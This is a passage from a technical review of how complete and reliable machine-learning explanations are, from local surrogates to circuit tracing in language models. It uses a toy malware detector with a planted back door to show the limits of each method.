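High precision also leaves room for exceptions. Marques-Silva and colleagues compared Anchors with their own algorithm on two monotone models. On a model of bankruptcy risk, Anchors needed an average of 1,217 queries, and 64.1 per cent of its rules had exceptions somewhere. On a model of diabetes, it needed an average of 2,967, and 18.8 per cent of its rules had exceptions. Their algorithm used 24 queries for the first model and 16 for the second, and its reasons had no exceptions. The comparison favours a method designed for monotone models, but it shows how much a correct assumption can help.

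Allowing exceptions also makes it harder to find a minimal rule. Adding a feature to an exact sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient, but adding one to a rule with exceptions can lower its precision. Under G, with each free feature present half of the time, {x1 = 1} has a precision of 0.75 for the flagged app. Fixing x3 = 1 as well lowers it to 0.5, because half of the copies now lack x4 and trigger the back door. The deletion algorithm can therefore stop at a set that still contains a smaller valid one. Bassan and colleagues report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a subset-minimal reason of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, while finding an exact one takes polynomial time.

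### Regions where a surrogate can be trusted

In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) ask how far from the explained input a local surrogate stays accurate. Their method takes a model f, a surrogate g, an input and a tolerance ε, and returns a box defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature. It certifies with 99 per cent confidence that |f − g| is below ε in at least 99 per cent of the box's volume.

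The algorithm first finds limits for each feature on its own, then merges features into larger groups. At each merge, it samples points, lists those where the surrogate fails, and looks for a large box that contains none of them. It then tests the box on new random points. If the surrogate fails at any of these, the algorithm adds that point to the list, finds another box and tests again. A single test at this confidence would need 459 samples without a failure. Repeated testing gives a bad box more chances to pass by luck, so each test gets only part of the permitted 1 per cent risk and needs more samples.

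On breast cancer data with 30 features, the algorithm needed an average of 245,000 model evaluations for a linear surrogate. A simpler method, which expands a small box one side at a time, needed 1.7 million and typically found a box with a volume about 15 orders of magnitude smaller. Havasi and colleagues also prove that approximating the largest possible box can require on the order of 30 choose 15 evaluations, or 155 million.

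The boxes can expose a misleading explanation. In one experiment, a surrogate gave a feature zero weight. The box was usually wide along that feature if the model also ignored it, but much narrower if the model used it. A narrow box is weaker evidence than a wide one, because the algorithm sometimes misses a larger valid box.

The guarantee suits continuous measurements better than yes-or-no features such as app permissions. An app described only by yes-or-no features sits at a corner of the feature space, and corners have no volume, so a surrogate could be accurate in 99 per cent of the space and still be wrong about every possible app.

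In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) seek a stronger statement that covers even the worst point in a region. They define fidelity as 1 − |f(x) − e(x)|, where f is the model and e(x) is the original input's explanation applied to a new input x. They then look for the largest cube around the original input in which fidelity never falls below a threshold such as 0.75. Their algorithm, Ecertify, doubles the cube's width if every sampled point meets the threshold and tries a smaller cube if one doesn't. It can sample each region uniformly or concentrate its queries around the points with the lowest fidelity so far.

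With Q uniform samples, the probability that the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum is at least

1 − exp(−Q · q),

where q is the share of the region whose fidelity is within ε of the minimum. If q is 1 per cent, 500 samples give a probability of 99.3 per cent. If q is one in 100,000, they guarantee only 0.5 per cent. The auditor does not know q, because it depends on the minimum that the samples are supposed to find. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled fidelities, using the threshold or the lowest observed value in place of the true minimum. A small pocket of very low fidelity that no sample hits will not affect the estimate, so the resulting probability is not a guarantee against one.

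In some synthetic tests, the algorithm certified regions that were too large. For a ten-dimensional function, the correct half-width was 0.1. With 10,000 queries, uniform sampling reached this value, but another strategy averaged 0.117, so some of its certified cubes contained violations. Even so, on a home-loan dataset, reusing each LIME explanation throughout its region took less than 20 per cent of the queries needed to explain every input separately.

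A known limit on the model's rate of change turns the estimate into a proof. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a linear explanation with coefficients a is exact at the original input. The error is then at most t at every point within a distance of

t / (‖a‖ + L),

without any further queries. For the flagged app with coefficients of 0.5 for each permission, L is √2 and ‖a‖ is about 0.71. A permitted error of 0.25 gives a distance of 0.118, and a ten-dimensional cube of half-width 0.037 fits inside it. The true half-width is 0.25, so the proof covers only a small part of the valid region. It also falls far short of removing a permission, which is a change of 1.

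### Soft stability

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts with an explanation that selects a set of features, such as the top quarter of an attribution. The method keeps those features, masks the rest and records the model's prediction. The explanation is hard-stable at radius r if restoring any set of up to r masked features leaves that prediction unchanged. Soft stability replaces this yes-or-no test with a stability rate, the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, an image classifier recognised a sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but changed its answer to "coral reef" when three more patches were visible.

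The procedure samples additions at random and counts how many preserve the prediction. With N samples, the measured rate is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the exception rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 samples. If every sample preserves the prediction, the sharper bound from the table of clean samples applies, and 299 samples are enough to show with the same confidence that the exception rate is at most 1 per cent. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but hard stability allows no exceptions. Their images have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49, so there are 529,544 ways to add up to three of the others. If just one of these changed the prediction, 299 samples would almost certainly miss it.

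An earlier method, MuS, does rule out exceptions, but only for a smoothed version of the original model. The smoothed model averages predictions over randomly masked copies of the input, which puts a known limit on how quickly its predictions can change. If each copy keeps a feature with probability λ, MuS can certify a radius of at most 1/(2λ) added features. Even at λ = 0.25, which noticeably reduces accuracy, that is only two features.

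Soft stability can detect the back door in G. If the explanation of the flagged app is {x1}, the ten possibilities at radius 1 are adding nothing or adding one of the other nine features. Adding x3 clears the app, so the stability rate is 0.9, compared with 1 under F. For the clean app, no set of its features produces a flag, so every explanation of it, including the empty one, has a stability rate of 1. A perfect rate is therefore no evidence that an explanation is informative.

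### Gradients estimated from queries

GEEX, the method of Cai and Wunder, replaces IG's gradients with estimates from queries. It adds random noise to points on the line between the baseline and the input. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the estimated gradient for feature i at a point x is the average of

f(x + noise) · noiseᵢ / σ².

If the output tends to be higher when the noise raises feature i, the average is positive. GEEX then turns these estimates into attributions as IG does.

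Cai and Wunder try to prove that the attributions converge to the correct sum as the number of queries grows, provided the noisy copies are centred on the point itself. Gaussian noise with a mean of zero meets this condition, but the proof has a gap: it discards the higher-order terms by multiplying both sides of an inequality by a quantity that can be negative, which would reverse the inequality. The estimates converge instead to the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original output averaged over the noise. GEEX is therefore additively complete for the smoothed model, and for the original only in the limit as σ also shrinks to zero.

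In the toy detector, the attributions for an app with x1 but not x2 should sum to 1. Even with unlimited queries, GEEX's sum would be about 0.64 for σ = 1, 0.83 for σ = 0.3 and 0.99 for σ = 0.01. For the flagged app, the errors at the two ends of the line cancel, so the sum is exactly 1.

Smoothing also helps when explaining a verdict instead of a score. IG returns ten zeros for the flagged app's verdict. GEEX averages over noise, which turns the verdict's jump into a slope, so with σ = 0.3 it would give each permission about 0.49. An auditor who receives only verdicts could use this, but only if the detector accepts fractional and negative feature values.

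With 5,000 queries per image, GEEX came close to IG. Cai and Wunder removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the average relative drop in confidence, where a higher score is better. With baseline values in place of the removed pixels, GEEX scored 0.947 on handwritten digits and IG 0.943. On the larger ImageNet photographs, GEEX scored 0.795, above LIME's 0.693 but below IG's 0.881. For those photographs, Cai and Wunder blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together, although their proof assumes independent noise for each feature.

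Additive completeness does not require access to the weights, because it concerns only f(x) and f(x′), which anyone who can query the model can obtain. Universal validity also depends on the outputs for inputs that nobody has queried. A practical proof of it usually has to use the model's internals, unless there are few enough inputs to try them all or the auditor has good grounds for an assumption such as monotonicity.

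## Surrogates for a whole model

A sufficient reason covers only the inputs that share certain feature values, whereas a global surrogate is a simpler model meant to imitate the original on every input, and so to be descriptively complete. The analyst labels many inputs with the original model's predictions, fits a decision tree or list of rules to those labels, and reports the surrogate's fidelity. For classifiers, this is usually the share of held-out inputs on which the two models agree.

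A tree with two tests gives the same verdict as the toy detector F on all 1,024 apps. It flags any app with x1, and flags an app without x1 only if x2 is present. For the back-doored detector G, a correct tree must also test x3 and x4. But if the analyst's data contain no app with x3 and without x4, the two-test tree also reaches 100 per cent fidelity to G on those data, although it is wrong about 192 possible apps.

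### Growing a tree with queries

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that can test a network on inputs outside the collected data. It generates new inputs by drawing each feature separately, using that feature's frequency in the training data, and then uses the network to classify them. If x3 and x4 each occur in half of the apps but always together, a quarter of the generated apps have x3 without x4, so TREPAN has a chance of finding G's back door.

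The tree grows as follows:

1. Label the training data with the network and start with a single node.
2. Pick the node with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs.
3. Gather at least 1,000 examples that belong at this node, using queries if the data run out, and choose the test that best separates the network's classes.
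4. End a new branch if further queries show, with 95 per cent confidence, that one class makes up at least 95 per cent of its inputs. Otherwise, keep the branch as a candidate for step 2.
5. Stop when no candidates remain or the tree has 15 tests.

A test in TREPAN can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", so TREPAN can describe F with one test, "at least one of x1 and x2".

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that fits a tree directly to the training data.

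| Dataset | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were small, with 9 to 12 tests on average, but on the promoter data they disagreed with the network on about one test example in seven.

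The rule in step 2 favours common inputs. A node that receives 0.1 per cent of inputs and gets them all wrong has a priority of 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. A node that receives half of the inputs and is 99 per cent faithful has a priority of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so TREPAN expands it first. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but the tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN expands the nodes that receive rare inputs. Step 4 also lets a branch end with up to 5 per cent of exceptions, which could include a back door.

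### What 99 per cent fidelity allows

If a surrogate is wrong about every member of a class that makes up a share r of the test set, and right about everything else, its fidelity is 1 − r. A surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity can therefore fail completely on any class that makes up 1 per cent or less of the test set.

In Drebin, 4.3 per cent of the apps are malicious. A tree that labels every app benign would agree with a perfectly accurate detector on 95.7 per cent of them. A tree with 99 per cent fidelity to that detector could still misclassify 23 per cent of the malicious apps, because the 1 per cent of apps on which the two disagree could all be among the 4.3 per cent that are malicious.

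Network traffic can be far more unbalanced. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) used the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset, which includes Heartbleed attacks. These make a vulnerable server reveal the contents of its memory. The test data had three Heartbleed samples and about 680,000 samples of the most common attack. A surrogate that missed all three and made no other mistake would have a fidelity above 99.999 per cent.

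Reporting fidelity for each class separately would expose that failure. So would an average that weights the dataset's 14 classes equally, because a zero on one class would cap it at 13/14, or 93 per cent. But even if the surrogate got all three Heartbleed samples right, its error rate on that class could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Scores for known classes also cannot reveal a trigger that nobody has labelled as a class.

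### Trustee

Jacobs and colleagues built a tool called Trustee to look for flaws in security models. Like TREPAN, it only queries the model. It fits a tree to a random 30 per cent of the data, finds the held-out inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, and adds those inputs to the data again with the model's outputs, so that they have more weight in later trees. With the suggested settings, it does this 50 times, keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, and prunes it to the ten branches that handle the most inputs. Trustee repeats the procedure ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others.

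Pruning makes the trees readable. For a classifier trained on CIC-IDS-2017, the full tree had 899 nodes, and keeping only the top three branches reduced it to a small diagram. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the discarded branches often reflect quirks of the training data. But a rare attack or a back door would also appear in those branches. The Heartbleed branch survived pruning because the researchers had resampled the training data to make all classes equally common. With the original proportions, it would have ranked near the bottom.

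Trustee's trees had a fidelity of at least 0.99 in all seven of the paper's case studies. In one, the model was a neural network that classifies traffic as coming from a virtual private network (VPN) or not, based on the first 784 bytes of a connection. Trustee's tree for this model had only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, and a fidelity of 1.00.

To check this tree, Jacobs and colleagues overwrote the three bytes in the VPN samples with values from other traffic. If the tree were right, the network would then have misclassified all of these samples, but its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, stayed at 0.955. About 90 per cent of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the other samples had, which shifted the bytes that followed and gave the network many other cues. Its score fell to 0.398 only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. The tree matched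 the network on every test sample but did not describe how the network would respond to a change in its input.

High fidelity is also not guaranteed for other data. For Kitsune, a neural network that scores how unusual traffic is, Jacobs and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.99, or 0.94 after pruning. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also used Trustee on Kitsune, but obtained 0.786 with a tree of 133,377 nodes and 0.697 with one of 19. For another detector, HorusEye, the fidelity was negative, which on the R² scale means the tree did worse than always predicting the average score.

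### Size, fidelity and coverage

Some models cannot be reproduced exactly by a small decision tree. One example is the detector that flags apps with at least five of ten suspicious features. If each test reads one feature, every path through the tree must continue until five features are known to be present or six are known to be absent. An exact tree therefore needs 462 leaves. TREPAN could express the same detector with a single test, "at least five of these ten", so a surrogate's complexity depends on which kinds of test it may use.

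Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third quantity, coverage, the size of the region the surrogate is meant to describe. Reducing coverage makes it easier for a surrogate to be both simple and faithful. For example, one can restrict the region around an app with all ten suspicious features to copies that lack at most five of them. The detector flags every copy in that region, so a surrogate that always outputs "flag" has perfect fidelity there. But it is nearly useless, because it shows nothing about what would change the verdict.

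Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend examining a range of regions instead of choosing one in advance. They suggest fixing one or two of the three quantities and studying the rest, for example by finding the most accurate linear model with at most k features in a given region. If two surrogates are equally simple and faithful, they prefer the one with more coverage because its explanation is more general. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the surrogate's size and the region the score covers.

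### Explaining a copy of the network

A surrogate can itself be unreadable. An auditor without access to a detector's parameters can train a second neural network to imitate it, then apply white-box methods to the copy. Warnecke and colleagues tried this on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, assuming the auditor could send unlimited queries. They trained three copies of each detector, with one, two and three layers of 200 units (the originals had two such layers), and used LRP to explain both the originals and the copies.

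The explanations of a copy and the original shared about 70 per cent of their top ten features for Drebin+ and about 55 per cent for Mimicus+. LRP involves no random sampling, so the differences between the explanations come from the networks.

The three copies of Drebin+ shared about 85 per cent of their top ten features with one another, more than they shared with the original. An auditor who judged the copies' explanations by how well they agreed with one another would therefore overestimate how well they matched the real detector.

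Warnecke and colleagues conclude that explaining a copy is better than applying a black-box method to the original, because the copies' explanations were closer to LRP's explanation of the original. But LRP also produced the copies' explanations, which gives them an advantage over LIME's or SHAP's in this comparison. It would have been more informative to remove the features each method ranked highest and see how the original detector responded.

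Stronger guarantees have the same problem. A verifier could prove that a set of features is sufficient for the surrogate's output, but the proof would not carry over to the original model.

### Is a perfect explanation redundant?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use models they can interpret directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. One reason is that an explanation with perfect fidelity, agreeing with the original model on every input, would be equivalent to that model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that disagrees on some inputs is wrong about them, and users may not know which they are.

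The toy detector fits the first half of this argument. The two-test tree gives the same verdict as the network on every app, so a company could deploy the tree and discard the network. But the network may have been useful for finding the tree. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on three. Replacing the networks with TREPAN's trees, however, would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

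Jacobs and colleagues reply that directly interpretable models are often impractical for network traffic, and that an incomplete explanation can still answer a specific question. One serious flaw is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, although proving it trustworthy would require checking everything.

In their Heartbleed experiment, for example, Trustee's tree recognised the attack from a single feature, the size of the largest packet the server sent back. This seemed suspiciously simple, so the researchers examined the recorded attacks and found that none had closed its connection between messages, which also made the total time between the server's packets unusually long. They generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection after each leak, and the classifier missed all of them.

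The new attacks still had large packets, so the tree would have recognised them. It therefore mispredicted the classifier's output on all 1,000, but it still led the researchers to a real flaw. Their conclusion does not depend on the tree's fidelity because they tested the original classifier. However, a reasonable-looking tree would not have given them comparable evidence that the classifier was sound.

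The VPN case gives Rudin's position some support. If three tests match a neural network on an entire benchmark, the benchmark may not require a neural network. Jacobs and colleagues note that a very small tree can mean the problem is simple enough to solve without machine learning.

### Completeness of a set of concepts

Trees that test individual features are of little use for photographs, since a single pixel means almost nothing. Concept-based explanations instead describe a network in terms of properties such as stripes or wheels, which they look for in its activations. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define the completeness of a set of concepts as how sufficient it is for the model's predictions. They measure it by comparing accuracies:

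completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing).

If the full model is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing is right 10 per cent and predictions from the concepts are right 82 per cent, completeness is (82 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.9. The formula uses the correct labels, not the model's predictions, so a score of 1 does not mean that the concepts reproduce the model. Two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on 20 per cent of the images. Yeh and colleagues also divide the score among the concepts with Shapley values, a method they call ConceptSHAP.

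Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts with the model's own outputs. They cut the model in two. The first part turns an input into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. An encoder converts the activations into concept values, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from those values. This gives three errors:

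- The reconstruction error (RE) is the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the model's output and the output that g computes from the rebuilt activations.
- The model completeness error (MCE) is the error that would remain if the best possible function computed the output from the concepts.

Each is a root mean square over a distribution of inputs. Kůr and colleagues prove that

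MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE,

where L is the most that g can amplify a change in the activations. The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by g is one of the functions that could compute the output from the concepts, and the best function is at least as good. The second follows from applying the definition of L to each input.

In the toy detector, the hidden neuron's output can serve as the only concept. It is 1 if an app has neither permission and 0 otherwise. Suppose the decoder returns 0.9 times the correct value. The rebuilt activation is off by 0.1 for a quarter of the apps and exact for the rest, so RE = 0.1 · √0.25 = 0.05. The final step, F = 1 − h, does not change the size of errors, so FE is also 0.05. But MCE is 0, because subtracting the concept from 1 gives the correct score for every app.

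A low MCE is a weak requirement because it allows any function of the concepts, however complicated. An encoder could give each distinct pattern of activations its own number. That number would be a single "concept" with an MCE of 0, but it would explain nothing. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that a separate evaluation is needed to tell whether concepts are meaningful.

They tested the bounds on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five concept-finding methods and sets of 5, 25 or 50 concepts. For the activations just before the last layer, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of L · RE. For activations further back, it was about a tenth. They also looked for better functions than the decoder followed by g, but the best ones reduced the error by only about 9 per cent.

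The framework also covers additive completeness for concepts. If the decoder and g are affine, the concepts' contributions and a constant baseline sum exactly to the reconstructed output, which differs from the original output by the fidelity error. For a nonlinear decoder, Kůr and colleagues prove an error bound based on how sharply the function curves, but in their tests it was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

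All these errors are averages, so rare failures can have little effect on them. An error of 10 on one input in 10,000, with no error elsewhere, gives a root mean square error of only 0.1. However, an analyst with access to the internals can calculate the fidelity error for the particular input being examined. This reveals a failure on that input but does not rule out failures on others.

### Replacement models for language models

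A similar approach can trace the computation inside a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, builds a "replacement model". Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's information separately. The replacement model keeps the attention blocks but replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder.

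The transcoder learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from many features, which are learned patterns of activity rather than inputs to the model. Only a few features are active at once. Each reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features used an average of 88 per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7 per cent, even with 30 million features.

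Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two versions of the replacement model. The full version uses the transcoder's reconstructions in every layer, so errors can build up. According to a summary of the Anthropic paper, Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, the largest transcoder matches the original's most likely next token on only 50 per cent of prompts. The local version is specific to one prompt and puts back whatever the transcoder missed:

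MLP output = contributions of the active features + error.

The local version also fixes the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. Its output therefore equals the original model's, and the direct effects between features are linear. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the input tokens influence the features and how the features influence one another and the output. The errors appear as separate nodes.

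Exact agreement on the prompt is not evidence that the features are right. A surrogate that gives every app a score of 0 also matches the toy detector perfectly if the analyst adds the error, F(x) − 0. The important quantity is how much of the computation passes through the error nodes, which *Circuit Tracing* measures with two scores. The replacement score is the share of the input's influence on the output that travels only through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from features or input tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more.

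Suppose the output gets 60 per cent of its influence from one feature and 40 per cent from an error, and that feature gets half of its own influence from the input and half from another error. Only 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 of the influence can be followed all the way back to the input, so the replacement score is 0.3. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.6, which gives

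(1 · 0.6 + 0.6 · 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.56.

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives credit for nodes that the features partly explain. In the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with transcoders that each cover a single layer. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39 per cent of the influence passed through errors.

Errors may matter most on the prompts where a guarantee would be most useful. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that error nodes carry a non-trivial share of the influence, especially for complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. The nodes have no labels, so a researcher can see that something is missing but not what it is.

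A graph with small errors can also mislead. Suppose one layer of a model computes whether x1 and x2 are both present, and a later layer combines the result with x3. A cross-layer feature could read all three inputs at the start and write the final answer directly into the later layer. The output would be correct, but the graph would show one step where the model takes two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small logical model whose true computation is known, and finds that the usual penalty for many active features can encourage it. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

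This makes one of the original results harder to interpret. In the 18-layer model, the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the cross-layer transcoder could have shortened them either by merging repeated steps or by skipping real ones. Neither the replacement score nor the completeness score can distinguish these cases, because both measure only how much influence bypasses the error nodes.

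Transcoders are white-box tools because they need the model's activations, but they give the researcher a fitted approximation, as LIME and TREPAN do. Arreche and Abdallah's argument that white-box methods avoid approximation therefore does not apply to them. Access to the internals does allow a test that queries alone do not. With *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, a researcher can set a feature to a new value and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts. A successful prediction supports that part of the graph only for the prompt tested.

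## What completeness adds to trust

Whether a guarantee is useful depends on what its reader needs to conclude. An analyst handling an alert has to decide what to do about one app, a developer wants to find the detector's flaws, and an outside auditor wants to check a company's claims about it. Researchers seldom test how well explanations serve such people. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and found user studies in only 14 per cent of cases.

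### Three users and four guarantees

Suppose an analyst receives an alert for the flagged app. Coverage completeness guarantees only that the analyst will get some explanation. IG's list, 0.5 for each permission, has additive completeness and accounts for the whole score. But an analyst who used it to predict the effect of removing one permission would expect the score to halve, when it would stay at 1. The sufficient reason {x1 = 1} supports the firmer conclusion that the permission to send text messages was enough for the flag, whatever else the app contained.

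The analyst still has to find out whether the app has a legitimate use for that permission, because all four properties concern the detector and not the app. The detector would also flag a harmless messaging app, and {x1 = 1} would be an equally valid reason for that false alarm.

A developer needs a guarantee mainly when a search for flaws finds nothing. A normal-looking list from IG is then weak reassurance, since IG missed G's back door. A set of sufficient reasons that covers every app can show that there is no back door. For F, three reasons cover every app: {x1 = 1}, {x2 = 1} and {x1 = 0, x2 = 0}. Each of the 1,024 apps matches at least one, so together they describe the whole detector. G needs six reasons, and one of them is the trigger, {x3 = 1, x4 = 0}. For a real detector, the list may be too long to read. The detector that requires five of ten suspicious features already needs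 252 reasons for its flags alone.

An auditor also has to consider where an explanation came from, because a correct sum does not show how the company produced the list. If the company supplies a sufficient reason with a proof, the auditor needs the parameters to check it, and some assurance that those parameters belong to the detector in use.

### From a strange explanation to a faulty model

Arreche and Abdallah argue that a wrong explanation from a white-box method implies "something inappropriate with the model". With a black-box method, they say, the fault could be in the model or the approximation.

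The inference works in some cases. Suppose a detector computes min(1, x1 + x2 + x7), where x7 is 1 if the app has a blue icon. For an app with only x7, IG gives 1 to x7 and 0 to everything else. If the IG values are exact, a non-zero attribution means that the score responds to that feature somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input, so the developer can be sure that the detector uses the colour of the icon. To decide that this is a fault, the developer also needs some knowledge of malware, which no explanation method supplies.

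A small weight from LIME would not support the same conclusion, because it could be sampling noise. But the developer can check with two queries, one for the app with a blue icon and one for the same app without it. If the scores differ, the detector uses the icon. Exact Shapley values also need no access to the internals, and a non-zero value for x7 would be as conclusive as one from IG. The inference therefore requires an exact calculation, but not necessarily a white-box method.

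An exact calculation can look strange even when nothing is wrong with the model. A developer who wants to know what caused the flag might think the plain gradient's ten zeros mean the detector is broken, when the score has only saturated.

A poor baseline can have the same effect. Suppose the developer uses a messaging app as the baseline, with x1 present and all other features absent, which the toy detector scores as 1. IG returns ten zeros for the flagged app, because the score is 1 everywhere on the line between the baseline and the app. For the clean app, it gives −1 to x1 and 0 to x2, as if only the first permission mattered. Both lists have the correct sum, and the detector is unchanged. Repeating the calculation with a second baseline is an easy way to catch this problem, since with the all-zeros baseline IG would again divide the flagged app's score equally between the permissions.

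The strength of the inference depends on how often a method gives strange explanations for sound models. Suppose one detector in ten has a serious flaw, and the method gives a strange explanation for 80 per cent of the flawed detectors. If it never does so for sound ones, a strange explanation proves that there is a flaw. If it does so for 20 per cent of them, the probability of a flaw is only

0.1 · 0.8 / (0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

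The toy detector shows that the rate for sound models is above zero, which contradicts Arreche and Abdallah's implicit claim that it is zero. Their own scores also count against the claim, because they differ greatly between methods on the same traffic. A strange explanation is a good reason to investigate a model, but a developer should confirm the fault by querying the model before retraining it.

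### Complete and still misled

Arreche and Abdallah also claim that an explanation method "automatically becomes more resilient if it is complete", because it can then determine whether an explanation is valid. They define completeness as the capacity to explain every sample correctly. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, since nobody can make such a method give a wrong explanation. But nobody has shown that IG, LRP or DeepLIFT has this capacity, and the claim does not follow from the weaker properties that researchers have proved or measured.

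Coverage completeness and robustness are independent. Arreche and Abdallah call a method robust if it keeps giving the same explanation when someone disturbs the input. LRP's epsilon rule returns ten zeros for every app the toy detector can receive, so it is perfectly robust but has no coverage.

The reverse case occurs with the stricter detector, min(x1, x2), if its features are measured on a continuous scale. With a baseline of zeros, IG attributes 1 to x1 and 0 to x2 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.01. When x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1, it attributes 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. The score is 1 both times, and both lists of attributions are non-empty and sum correctly, yet a 1 per cent difference in the inputs moves all the credit from x1 to x2.

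A method that answers on every input can even do more harm than one that sometimes fails visibly. An analyst who sees ten zeros knows that the explanation has failed and can try something else, but a plausible list of the wrong features gives no such warning. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and documents how researchers have manipulated the explanations of both white-box and black-box methods.

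Universal validity provides some resilience. If {x1 = 1} is a sufficient reason for a flag, it remains one for every altered copy of the app that keeps x1 = 1, whatever an attacker does to the other nine features. But this guarantee applies to the explanation and doesn't make the detector's verdict correct. Under G, an attacker can still use the back door, and the method will correctly explain why the detector let the malware through.

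### Experiments with people

In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues tested how the soundness and descriptive completeness of explanations affect people's understanding. They built a music recommender that chose artists by comparing the listener with 15 similar listeners, and chose songs with an ensemble of 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommendations, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it.

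The researchers varied soundness by changing the explanation of how the system chose songs. Two of the four groups saw trees from the real ensemble, and the other two saw surrogates fitted to its predictions. The researchers varied completeness by changing how many similar listeners they showed and whether they included the system's confidence and an overview of the process.

| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of song choice | Similar listeners shown | Understanding |
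|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Trees from the real ensemble | 15 | Three of the top four scores |
| Medium | Medium | One surrogate tree | 10 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Trees from the real ensemble | 5 | Among the worst |
| Low | High | Surrogate tree with a single feature | 15 | Second-highest average |

The understanding score was the number of correct statements a person made minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. People in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it did not, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups. High soundness alone had no such benefit. People who saw the real ensemble expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times versus 3.3).

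Kulesza and colleagues found a different pattern for trust, which they measured by adding each person's ratings of how accurate and how complete the explanations seemed. The three lowest totals came from the group with the single-feature surrogate, one of whom could not understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanation. Most people in the group with high soundness and high completeness gave high ratings. But participants could hardly tell accuracy from completeness, and their ratings for the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The group with the single-feature surrogate rightly doubted its accuracy, but also wrongly thought it left a lot out.

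With four or five people per group, these results are suggestive at best, and they concern trust in the explanations rather than in the system. They are still a reason for caution about simple surrogates, because people can learn a good deal from an explanation that covers everything in a simplified form and yet lose confidence in it.

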